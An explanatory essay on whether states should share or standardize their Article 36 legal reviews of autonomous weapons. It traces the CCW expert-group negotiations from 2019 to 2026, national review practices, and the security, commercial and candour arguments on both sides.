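# Should states share or standardize their legal reviews of autonomous weapons?

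## What a weapons review is and what states have agreed about sharing it

A weapons review, or legal review, is a state's own assessment of whether international law would prohibit the use of a particular weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of international armed conflict, requires its parties to review every new weapon. States usually conduct these reviews inside their defence ministries, and few publish anything about them.

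This rather obscure duty has become a subject of diplomacy because of autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, the term in UN documents. Part of that draft covered legal reviews, including one sentence on whether states should tell one another how they carry them out.

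### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 covers new weapons and new ways of fighting, and it applies at four stages: "study, development, acquisition or adoption". It requires a party to determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the party, would prohibit use of the weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances.

The four stages cover the different ways an army gets a weapon. A state that designs its own weapons has to review them when it studies a concept and again as it settles the design. A state that buys from abroad has to do so at acquisition. It cannot simply rely on the seller's review, because the two states may be party to different treaties and may plan to use the weapon differently. Adoption is the decision to bring the weapon into service. In practice, much of this happens during procurement, and the Stockholm International Peace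 Research Institute (SIPRI) placed legal reviews there in a briefing for delegates, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed for March 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, set out the usual order of questions for a legal review in a 2006 guide. A reviewer could apply them to an imaginary drone that circles over an area, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives on any radar it finds.

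The reviewer first checks whether a treaty that the state has joined, or a rule of customary law, bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties do for blinding lasers and chemical weapons. No such ban covers the radar-hunting drone. The reviewer then applies the rule against causing combatants superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The drone probably passes if it carries an ordinary explosive warhead.

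The reviewer then asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. If the drone's sensor and software cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one at a nearby airport, the answer may depend on where the army plans to fly it. The reviewer also checks other rules, including the Protocol's ban on methods expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Under the ICRC's guide, the reviewer also considers the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that no treaty covers.

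The remaining question is what conditions to place on the weapon's use. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. A person firing a rifle does nearly all of this. An autonomous system does part of it itself, so the reviewer needs test results to judge how well the system performs. The reviewer might approve the drone for use at sea and in open desert, forbid its use within some distance of an airport, and limit how long it may search.

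A review therefore often ends in a conditional approval, and the conditions can be its most informative part. A state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, because the diplomats who drafted the article recorded that it concerns normal or expected use. They also recorded that one state's finding does not bind other states.

### What the article leaves open

Article 36 sets no procedure for reviews and does not specify who should carry them out, what evidence the reviewers need, whether engineers or doctors take part, or whether anyone may overrule the reviewers. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the article implies a duty to set up internal procedures for deciding whether a weapon is legal, and other parties can ask to be informed about these procedures. The commentary identifies no duty under the article to publish a review's conclusions or share them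 with another state.

States went slightly further than this in non-binding texts well before they began discussing autonomous weapons. In 1999, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement, encouraged states to exchange information and be transparent, wherever possible, about their review mechanisms, procedures and evaluations. The 2003 conference urged states that already had review procedures to work with the ICRC to facilitate a voluntary exchange of experience on them. The word "evaluations" in the 1999 text comes close to covering the findings themselves, but the 2003 text, like nearly everything since, covers only procedures.

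The number of states that conduct reviews is uncertain because none has to report them. Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in 2023. The ICRC's January 2006 guide identified only eight states with a review mechanism. Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States had given the ICRC the documents establishing theirs, while France and the United Kingdom had said that they carried out reviews under internal instructions. Most later estimates are around twenty or fewer. All these figures are minimums, because they leave out states that review their weapons without disclosing it.

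Being party to the Protocol also does not predict which states review their weapons. The United States never ratified the Protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974. Ukraine's delegation said in Geneva on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have developed effective procedures, while some parties have none. The source is an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

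### Practice, findings and standards

Proposals to "open up" weapons reviews can mean quite different things.

States share practice when they tell each other how they review weapons without revealing their conclusions about any particular weapon. In March 2025, for example, Australia convened an expert meeting in Geneva where government specialists presented their national practices.

A state discloses findings when it reveals the conclusion, reasoning or test data of a particular review. For example, the owner of the radar-hunting drone might tell a neighbour that its lawyers had barred the drone from flying near airports, and share the error rates behind that decision.

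Common standards would be agreed criteria, steps or evidence that every state's review had to use. One possible basis is a field manual from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which previewed it to delegates in March 2026. The manual sets out realistic combat scenarios with guiding questions to support states' legal analysis. Its use is voluntary, but if states agreed that every review of an autonomous weapon must answer those questions, the manual would become a common standard.

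A state can accept any one of these and refuse the others. For example, two armies could follow an identical checklist without ever showing each other a completed copy, and two allies could exchange full findings that they had reached by unrelated methods. This distinction matters for reading the UN texts, which encourage an exchange of practice.

### The wording in the UN talks, 2019 to 2026

The GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed them that November. Principle (e) closely follows Article 36. Under it, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The opening phrase ties this duty to "States' obligations under international law", which allowed governments outside the Protocol to accept it. The principle does not mention sharing between states.

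The body of the Group's 2019 report left each state free to decide how to conduct its reviews. It added that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial, bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information, and both reservations have persisted.

The next substantive consensus came in May 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, that year's report says that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. This matters to reviewers because it suggests that a single verdict before purchase may not be enough for a system whose software keeps changing.

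From 2024 the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts known as the rolling text. Under the fourth part of the 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should conduct reviews in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of LAWS. They should also review later modifications that significantly affect how a system finds and engages targets. This provision on modifications became contentious. The text also encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", with the same limits as in 2019 for national security and proprietary information.

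The sentence differs little from the wording of the 2019 report, six years earlier. That report said an exchange "could be beneficial", whereas in the draft states encouraged one. The draft also replaced "best practices" with "relevant practices", which avoids having to decide whose practices are best. It did not ask for findings or propose a common method.

This part of the December draft listed reviews among the measures that states, "in addition to their legal obligations, should" take. Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to conduct reviews, so "should" made a legal duty look like a recommendation. Participants raised this at an online consultation on 28 January 2026, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. On 4 March Stop Killer Robots (2026), a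 coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the Group to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" and reminded it that Article 36 makes reviews mandatory.

The chair circulated a draft final report in July. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve the draft's set of elements as a baseline, including the life-cycle paragraphs on testing. By the time the Group debated the text on 2 September, legal reviews had their own paragraph, 39, and the wording had changed to say that states "must, in accordance with their legal obligations", conduct them. Utrecht University's delegation welcomed both changes, arguing that most states do have a legal duty to conduct reviews.

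The new wording is firmer than the old, but it requires states to do only what they were already bound to do. For parties to the Protocol, that means what Article 36 requires, while some governments believe that states outside it have no particular obligation. Ukraine hoped the paragraph would do more. Its delegation described weapons reviews as an emerging standard of international law and argued that adopting the text could help that standard develop, whatever form the instrument took.

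In the same debate, Britain gave the clearest support for the sentence on exchange. Its delegate wanted the first half of the subparagraph cut back towards the language of Guiding Principle (e), and said the subparagraph's "particular value" lay in the second half, which encourages voluntary exchange. The delegate argued that states can build confidence in each other's standards through exchange. No delegation that spoke later that afternoon opposed the sentence.

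The chair adjusted the paragraph again over the next two days. On 3 September the chair introduced a revised draft and explained that new language in paragraph 38 addressed concerns over "varying national obligations". Paragraph 38 was evidently the reviews paragraph, renumbered after an earlier deletion. In the same session, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States asked the Group to keep statements of existing law separate from everything else, since delegations belong to different treaties. By the evening of 4 September the paragraph was number 37. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, then put on record that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required it to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The chair agreed to record the statement, according to the United Nations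 transcript.

The Group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that night. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the date as 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, which fits the chair's proposal to "stop the clock". The text kept changing until the last evening, so the phrases quoted above from December and 2 September come from drafts and may differ from the adopted wording.

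Human Rights Watch called the outcome "significantly watered down" and says the Group's final report dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report also refers to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Article 36 still requires parties to the Protocol to review weapons against any rule of international law that binds them, so a review against humanitarian law alone would fall short.

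### The November 2026 decision

The September report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The report is not a treaty and does not require states to exchange anything.

Governments wanted different things from that second step. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia asked for a new mandate that would keep the Group a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another deliberative mandate would solve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but decisions require consensus.

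On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The wording on weapons reviews is therefore open again, and over the next two years states could write a duty to exchange practice into the new text, keep the present encouragement or leave the matter out.

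### Commitments outside the CCW

Two other sets of texts deal with military AI more broadly, and both are political commitments without legal force.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and reissued it with other governments' endorsement that November. It gives legal reviews as an example of the "appropriate steps" that states should take to keep military AI within their obligations. It also commits endorsing states to release appropriate information about how they implement its measures, and to keep discussing with one another how to develop and use military AI lawfully. The commitment to release information covers how states conduct legal reviews, but each government judges what is appropriate to share. By late November 2024, the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, which did not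 include China or Russia.

The other set comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, issued a Call to Action that invited states to exchange good practices and lessons learned and addressed legality in general terms. Around 60 governments backed it, including the United States and China. The Blueprint for Action, issued in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific, encouraging states to develop effective legal review procedures and, in the same passage, to exchange information and consult on good practices. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not.

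Support had fallen by February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration of twenty principles, according to Reuters. One principle concerns sharing information on national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security". Oversight arrangements are a wider category than weapons reviews but would naturally include review procedures, and the qualification resembles the one in the Geneva drafts. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed. China again did not sign, and neither did the United States, whose own 2023 declaration had asked other governments to publish similar information.

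## The case for keeping reviews national and confidential

Delegations in Geneva seldom argue for secrecy at length. They cite the two reservations in the sentence on exchange, national security and proprietary information, and spend most of their speaking time debating the choice of verbs. There is a serious case behind those reservations, but it is much stronger against disclosing the findings of reviews than against sharing how states conduct them.

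### What a review would tell an enemy

The most useful test results in a review are the failures, because they show which weather, terrain or lookalike objects led the system to choose the wrong target. Reviewers turn these failures into conditions of use. If they approve the radar-hunting drone but forbid flights near airports, an enemy who reads the approval will park its radars beside a runway. If the enemy also reads the error rates, it can build decoys that reproduce the signals that confused the drone.

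Publishing a review can reveal more about an autonomous weapon than about an older one. *The Army Lawyer*, the US Army's legal journal, printed the review of a combat shotgun in 1997, but it was of little use to opponents because everyone already knew what a shotgun does. An autonomous weapon's weakness may lie in its software. Drones of the same type usually run the same software, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest until the manufacturer fixes the fault. Article 36 reviews also begin while a state is still studying a weapon, so prompt publication would reveal programmes unknown to rivals.

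This argument is hard to answer for test data and conditions of use. A state could publish only the verdict, but an outsider would learn almost nothing from "lawful, with conditions", and most details that would help the outsider check the verdict would also help an enemy.

Sharing review practices avoids the problem, because a ministry can explain who sits on its review panel, when the panel meets and whether it can halt a purchase, all without mentioning a weapon. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning session on 2 September 2026, Chile's delegation supported a voluntary exchange because states need not include sensitive or confidential material.

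Defenders of confidentiality can reply that if states describe their review procedures without disclosing data on any weapon, they prove little about any weapon. A government could describe an admirable procedure and still have approved a drone on thin evidence, or never have submitted it for review. That is true, but so few states are known to review weapons that a neighbour would still learn something from a credible account of a working procedure. It is also an odd argument for confidentiality, since the obvious remedy for weak evidence is to disclose more.

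### Data that belong to companies

Armies buy many of their weapons from private firms. The maker may own the source code, the training data and some of the test records, and the contract may let the government use them only for stated purposes. An official who passed them to a foreign ministry could breach the contract and, in the United States, commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. Supporters of confidentiality also argue that disclosure would make the reviews worse, because a company that expects its data to be shared abroad will hand over as little as it can, and reviewers will then know less about a system that was already hard to understand.

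The United Arab Emirates defended the reservations in the same session, saying that they keep the exchange voluntary and protect sensitive technological information.

A ministry can, however, negotiate and pay for the right to show test results to an ally under confidentiality terms, although it will have less leverage when the supplier is foreign or the product is already on the market. The ministry also owns plenty of relevant material, such as its checklist and the standard clause it uses to demand test data from suppliers. For a small state that imports its weapons, a good clause may be the most useful thing another government could offer. The importer can use the clause without knowing what anyone else's tests showed, so the objection that shared practice proves little hardly matters here.

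### Frank advice

Weapons reviewers advise officials who usually want the weapon. A lawyer who distrusts the test results helps most by saying so bluntly and early. A lawyer who expects foreign governments or journalists to read the advice may soften those doubts, or voice them in a meeting and leave no record. The US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Upjohn* (1981), a case about a company's internal inquiry, explaining that legal privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients.

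This argument for confidentiality rests on analogy rather than on measurements of how weapons reviewers write, and the analogies support both sides. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch, publishes some of its opinions and continues to give advice. In 2002 it wrote a secret memo that defined torture very narrowly. Secrecy protected this poor advice until the memo leaked, and the Justice Department withdrew it in 2004.

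The need for candour is a good reason to keep drafts and internal disagreements private. It is a weaker reason to withhold a short statement of the conclusion, which officials can write separately, and no reason to hide the procedure. Outsiders who learned only the procedure would know that the lawyers can reject a weapon, but not whether they ever have. A ministry could partly address this by publishing how many weapons its reviewers had rejected or restricted over ten years, without naming them.

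### Different treaties, different answers

A legal review applies the rules that bind the state conducting it. Suppose a drone scatters dozens of unguided bomblets. A party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions would have to reject it, while a state outside that treaty might approve it with conditions. Both reviewers could be right, so no outside body could give one answer for all states. The GGE's chair acknowledged to delegations on 2 September that their differing obligations had made the drafting difficult throughout.

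This is a sound objection to an international weapons tribunal, but the draft paragraph on reviews did not propose one. The objection does not justify secrecy, because a ministry could publish its finding with a list of the treaties it applied, and foreign readers could account for any differences from their own country's obligations. States could also compare methods, although a state that copied another's procedure exactly would still have to reach its own verdict.

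### What the United States publishes and withholds

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I and reviews its weapons under its own policy, which the Pentagon publishes. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the first approval and a full review before the second. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review is still required. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the department needs to update its definitions, which determine which weapons require senior approval.

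Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, revised in July 2023, reviewers mainly ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. If the weapon passes, they consider any legal restrictions on that type of weapon and may recommend measures such as training or rules of engagement. The manual treats distinction and proportionality as duties of the people who use a weapon. An American review therefore has to cover less than the ICRC's list of questions.

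American diplomats have also explained this approach to the GGE, notably in a 2017 working paper on autonomy in weapon systems and a 2019 paper on implementing humanitarian law. Their submissions argue for the technology too. In a 2020 written statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the US delegation held that taking advantage of the opportunities can be as important as minimising the risks.

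The Pentagon does not routinely release reviews of particular weapons or the test data behind them, and the shotgun review is one of a few exceptions. The Freedom of Information Act allows it to withhold properly classified defence information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and privileged legal advice. Congress wrote the arguments about security, commercial confidentiality and candid legal advice into law long before anyone raised them about autonomous weapons. The same government publishes its review procedures online, which is fairly good evidence that a state can share its practice in some detail without disclosing findings.

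### What the United States asked for in September 2026

On 2 September, the American delegation objected to several parts of the reviews paragraph, then numbered 39. It rejected the word "must" in the opening line. It also rejected "across the life cycle", noting that Article 36 mentions specific stages, and wanted the paragraph to cover only "new" weapons, as the article does. It proposed using the language of Guiding Principle (e), which the Group had already negotiated carefully, rather than renegotiating these points. South Korea thought this worth considering.

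Replacing the whole paragraph with the principle would have removed the sentence encouraging states to exchange practice, because the principle has no clause on exchange. The United States may not have wanted this. Its delegation did not criticise the sentence, and Britain, which also wanted to return to the principle's language, argued that afternoon for keeping the exchange.

The next day's session supports the more cautious reading. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the American delegate proposed deleting "must" so that the line would refer to states acting in accordance with their legal obligations. On sub-paragraph (a), which contained the exchange sentence, the delegate had only "very minor technical suggestions" and did not list them. The firm refusal concerned sub-paragraph (b), on modified weapons. The United States had also joined the consensus on the 2019 report,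 which included a sentence on voluntary exchange. The September debates contain no American objection to voluntary exchange, although none of this amounts to enthusiasm for it.

The American position on "must" was less clear-cut. As Sweden pointed out on 2 September, Guiding Principle (e) contains the word, as does the Group's 2023 report, and both tie it to states' obligations under international law. The chair's draft did the same. Norway explained that the drafters had included this qualification, along with "as appropriate", because some states are not party to the Protocol, and it refused to weaken "must" to "should". The chair's paragraph differed substantively from the principle in its references to the life cycle, modifications and the exchange, and the United States contested only the first two.

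### Russia's argument that reviews make new rules redundant

Russia holds that existing law is enough. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control.

A week earlier, Russia had applied this view to a draft paragraph that would have barred states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Russia argued that states have a clear duty to review weapons, and that a weapon incapable of lawful use fails its review and so never enters production. It said a separate ban would imply that a state might build such weapons anyway, and would therefore contradict the paragraph on reviews.

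Austria and Norway answered that the review requirement and the manufacturing ban work together, because the review determines whether a weapon is unlawful and the ban makes clear that the state may not manufacture one that is. The chair removed the ban from the next draft, but that does not show that the Group accepted Russia's reasoning, because other states had objected for different reasons. Türkiye, Israel and India argued that humanitarian law generally governs the use of weapons rather than their production, while France and South Korea wanted room to build small numbers for research or countermeasures.

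Russia's argument holds only if states conduct reviews and officials obey the results, and Article 36 does not settle whether a minister may overrule the reviewers. If Russia wants other governments to accept national reviews as a substitute for new prohibitions, those governments have a fair reason to ask how its reviews work. Russia is a party to the Protocol, so the duty to conduct reviews applies to it. Its record on outside scrutiny is not encouraging, since in 2019 it withdrew its acceptance of the competence of the fact-finding commission that the Protocol established to investigate serious violations.

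Even so, Russia did not criticize the sentence on exchange. On 2 September it accepted the chair's wording for one part of the paragraph on reviews, apparently the part containing that sentence, and asked the Group to delete the part on modified weapons as superfluous.

In November, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose a push to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report, and governments settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

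### Türkiye, China and Israel

Türkiye objected mainly to the source of the wording. As a state that is not party to the Protocol, it asked the Group to delete the list of stages taken from Article 36 and to replace "must" with "should". On 3 September it complained that the new draft had dropped "as appropriate", the qualifier that had allowed it to accept "must". In its closing statement the next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye denied that accepting the text meant recognising its rules as settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they had joined.

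Türkiye included its proviso about source code and training data in the same statement, to guard against a demand that was not in the December draft. A government can hold this position and still describe its review procedure to others.

China also wanted "should" instead of "must" in the reviews paragraph, arguing that an international text does not necessarily lose authority without "must". Unlike Türkiye, China is a party to Additional Protocol I and already has a duty to review its weapons, so "should" would have understated its own obligation. In the same speech, China asked the Group to respect each country's jurisdiction, national circumstances and military context. That request concerned a provision on testing, about whether weapons should be predictable, explainable and traceable, but the objection would apply equally to common standards for reviewers.

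Israel supported the American requests to remove "must" and add "new". It also wanted reviews to follow states' obligations under "applicable IHL" instead of international law, to avoid a broader legal standard. Reviewers following that wording could leave out human rights law, for example. Israel's delegation made no request about who should see the result of a review.

No delegation that spoke on the morning of 2 September opposed voluntary exchange, and some governments with security concerns supported it. Pakistan, which has signed but not ratified the Protocol, welcomed the exchange with its safeguards for national security and did not want the language "disturbed in either direction". India, also not a party to the Protocol, proposed moving the sentence into a separate paragraph that would apply to all states. A government could then compare review practices with others without first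 conceding that it had a treaty duty to conduct reviews.

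## The case for sharing practice and setting common standards

For more than twenty years, the ICRC has been asking states to compare their weapons reviews, and its request is modest. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) lets each state decide who may read its review findings. It also gives reasons for disclosing them, including the value of sharing experience and every state's duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law. That duty matters most when a reviewer has found a weapon unlawful, since other armies may be thinking of buying it.

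Lawand was firmer about procedures. Article 84 of the Protocol requires parties to send one another the "laws and regulations" they adopt to apply it, so Lawand concluded that they must share their procedures for reviewing weapons. Governments could dispute this by arguing that a ministry's internal instructions are neither laws nor regulations. Five of the six procedures that the ICRC had obtained by 2006 were ministry directives, orders or instructions.

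Ten years later, the ICRC still insisted that states share their review processes, "not necessarily the outcomes", according to its *Legal review of new weapons* (2016), an account of a round table in Sanremo.

The guide also asks for little standardisation. Under it, every party needs a standing procedure, impartial reviewers who know the law, and advice from several fields, including medicine and engineering. An unfavourable finding should stop the purchase. States can otherwise arrange their reviews as they like, and the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* describes the guide as "not a definitive statement" of how to review a weapon.

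In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It did not propose sharing between states or common criteria for reviewers. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that it put these restrictions first because reviews, though still essential, cannot replace limits that states agree on together.

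### SIPRI's research

The practical argument for sharing is that testing an autonomous weapon takes money and scarce technical skill. SIPRI argued in an early paper that governments therefore have a strong incentive to pool what they learn.

In September 2017, SIPRI held a conference on the subject with the Swedish, Dutch and Canadian governments. It drew 75 experts, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *SIPRI conference on Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*. Drawing on the conference, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) concluded in *Article 36 Reviews* that cyber weapons, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement pose similar problems for reviewers despite their technical differences. If so, a lawyer who has worked out how to review malware may be able to help a colleague review a drone. However, the finding is based on expert discussion, not on a comparison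 of actual reviews.

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) draws on governments' answers to a questionnaire to describe procedures in the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, including Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Each entry covers who conducts reviews, how the state interprets its obligations and what methods it uses. The compendium is useful to a ministry designing its own procedure, but it relies on governments' descriptions of themselves.

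In the SIPRI study *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine how armies buy AI, drawing on public documents, a closed workshop and interviews with officials and other experts. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the work. Goussac and Boulanin found that armies are speeding up procurement by working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps and trying new ways to check that systems are lawful and safe. Even with the workshop and interviews, they had difficulty establishing how states apply their responsible AI commitments when buying. That is a fairly strong argument for sharing practice, since a foreign ministry with fewer contacts would presumably learn less.

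Goussac and Boulanin recommended that states write these commitments into their procurement rules and discuss procurement in international talks, because each government is working through the same questions alone. They also recommended that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. A published error limit would show other governments how strict a buyer is without revealing where a particular weapon fails.

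### What Australia, Britain and the Netherlands have published

Australia's defence department issued an instruction in June 2005 that made the head of the defence force's legal service responsible for legal reviews of weapons. The chief of capability development had to request reviews as major projects moved through approval. Other defence agencies supplied ballistics data, assessments of the weapon's effects and expert staff. The instruction also covered modifications made in the field, and it required the legal service to keep a copy of every review in a register. Australia explained its review process to the GGE in a 2018 working paper, and in 2019 it described its wider system for controlling weapons, from design to evaluation after use. It does not publish the register, although its freedom of information law applies to reviews, with exemptions for national security.

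Britain has become more open about its weapon reviews. In 2006 the only public description was a passage in the 2004 military manual, under which lawyers review a weapon in stages, from concept to purchase. In 2016 the Ministry of Defence published *UK Weapon Reviews*, a short account of the process. Military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct the reviews. Colonel Richard Batty of the centre told the Sanremo round table that reviews should start very early and draw on a wide range of expertise.

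More recent British documents concern AI in general. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires safe and responsible practices in all defence projects that include AI. A year later the ministry launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which tests models against its benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Reviewers could use the results as evidence. But Goussac and Boulanin point out that the ministry's 2024 procurement model does not explain how commitments on responsible AI are incorporated into purchases. An outsider can learn who reviews a British weapon and roughly when, but not what test result would satisfy the lawyers.

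The Dutch defence minister set up an advisory committee on international law and conventional weapons by a directive of May 1978, a few months before the Protocol entered into force. Lawand cites the directive to show that the committee exists, but cites the Australian instruction, not the Dutch directive, on the timing of reviews and record-keeping. Dutch officials later described their methods in answer to SIPRI's questionnaire. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on review mechanisms to the GGE.

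None of the three governments routinely publishes the conclusions of its reviews. Practice elsewhere suggests this is partly a choice. Lawand reported in 2006 that most American review reports were unclassified and the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though few have appeared in print.

### The expert meetings in Sydney and Geneva

The Australian Defence Force held expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024. Government and outside experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States attended the 2024 meeting. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues wrote the report on that meeting, and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) reproduced its introduction in *Weapons*.

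Officials spent the first day describing how their countries review weapons. The participants then discussed problems that autonomy makes worse, such as how to define key terms, what manufacturers should contribute, and whether a review is a continuing process or a single result. They also discussed "Elements of Good Practice", which the organisers handled separately from the report. Wolf and colleagues concluded that reviews remain "far from universal" and described the participants as a growing community of practice among like-minded states.

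Australia held the third meeting with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security in Geneva in March 2025. After the national presentations, the participants considered how the ICRC, civil society and academics could support reviewers, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The organisers presented the exchange as voluntary and intended it to improve practice.

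The 2024 meeting report and SIPRI's 2026 study both describe legal reviews as a way to build confidence between states. But the field has few specialists, and Goussac helped write both documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Does sharing build confidence?

Britain relied on this idea in September 2026, when it said the main value of the paragraph on reviews was the exchange of practice. The argument is that when a government describes how it reviews weapons, other governments believe it, conclude that its weapons are more likely to be lawful, and so mistrust it less.

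The case for sharing depends on governments being willing to discuss their reviews. The ICRC's 2006 list, SIPRI's compendium and the 2024 Sydney meeting together include only twelve states. Eleven are Western democracies and the other is Singapore. China, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye appear in none of the three.

The GGE's debate on 2 September suggests that more states could take part in exchanging review practice. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Chile supported exchange, and India's separate paragraph on it, "39 bis", would have addressed every state.

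However, the conditions that Pakistan, the Emirates and Chile attached let a government withhold anything sensitive or decline to take part at all. When a government shares nothing, other states cannot tell whether it is guarding a secret or has no review procedure to describe.

Neighbouring states also have to believe what they are told about a state's legal reviews. A published directive is more convincing than a speech because auditors and parliaments can hold officials to it. At expert meetings, foreign lawyers can ask difficult questions, but they learn less from a presentation than they would from inspecting the review file.

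An honest account of a state's review procedure is evidence only that its weapons are generally lawful. A neighbour worried about a particular drone would need the findings or the test data. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate was careful to speak of confidence "in the standards applied to legal reviews", which sharing such accounts can plausibly produce.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sharing will reduce mistrust between rivals. The states that have shared their review practices are mostly allies with little reason to fear one another's drones, and it is hard to find a government that has come to trust a rival more after learning how its lawyers work. The idea has some support outside the Western group. At Sanremo, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov of the Russian Association of International Law argued that conducting reviews is in the interest even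 of states that worry about their arms exports. But this is a scholar's opinion, not evidence of what the Russian government would do.

### Does sharing lead to more or better reviews?

Exchange could be worthwhile even without reassuring rivals if it helped states start reviewing weapons or review them better. The evidence that it does so is thin. In 2006 the ICRC could name eight states that reviewed weapons, and in 2016 its legal adviser Gilles Giacca put the number at 15 to 20. New Zealand and Switzerland are in SIPRI's 2017 compendium but not on the 2006 list. Some of the newly counted states may have started reviews after learning from others, but some may already have been reviewing weapons in 2006 without telling the ICRC.

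At the Red Cross and Red Crescent conference in 2003, Canada and Denmark pledged to re-examine their procedures for developing or acquiring weapons. This is the clearest link between an international meeting and a national decision, but it is modest, because a pledge to re-examine a procedure does not ensure better reviews.

A progress report for the Red Cross movement's 2017 Council of Delegates described progress on reviews as "slow" despite the issues raised by new technology. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) still saw challenges in getting states to conduct rigorous reviews. By then the conference resolution encouraging exchange was more than twenty years old. Exchange has clearly not been enough to make reviews common, though they might have spread even more slowly without the resolution.

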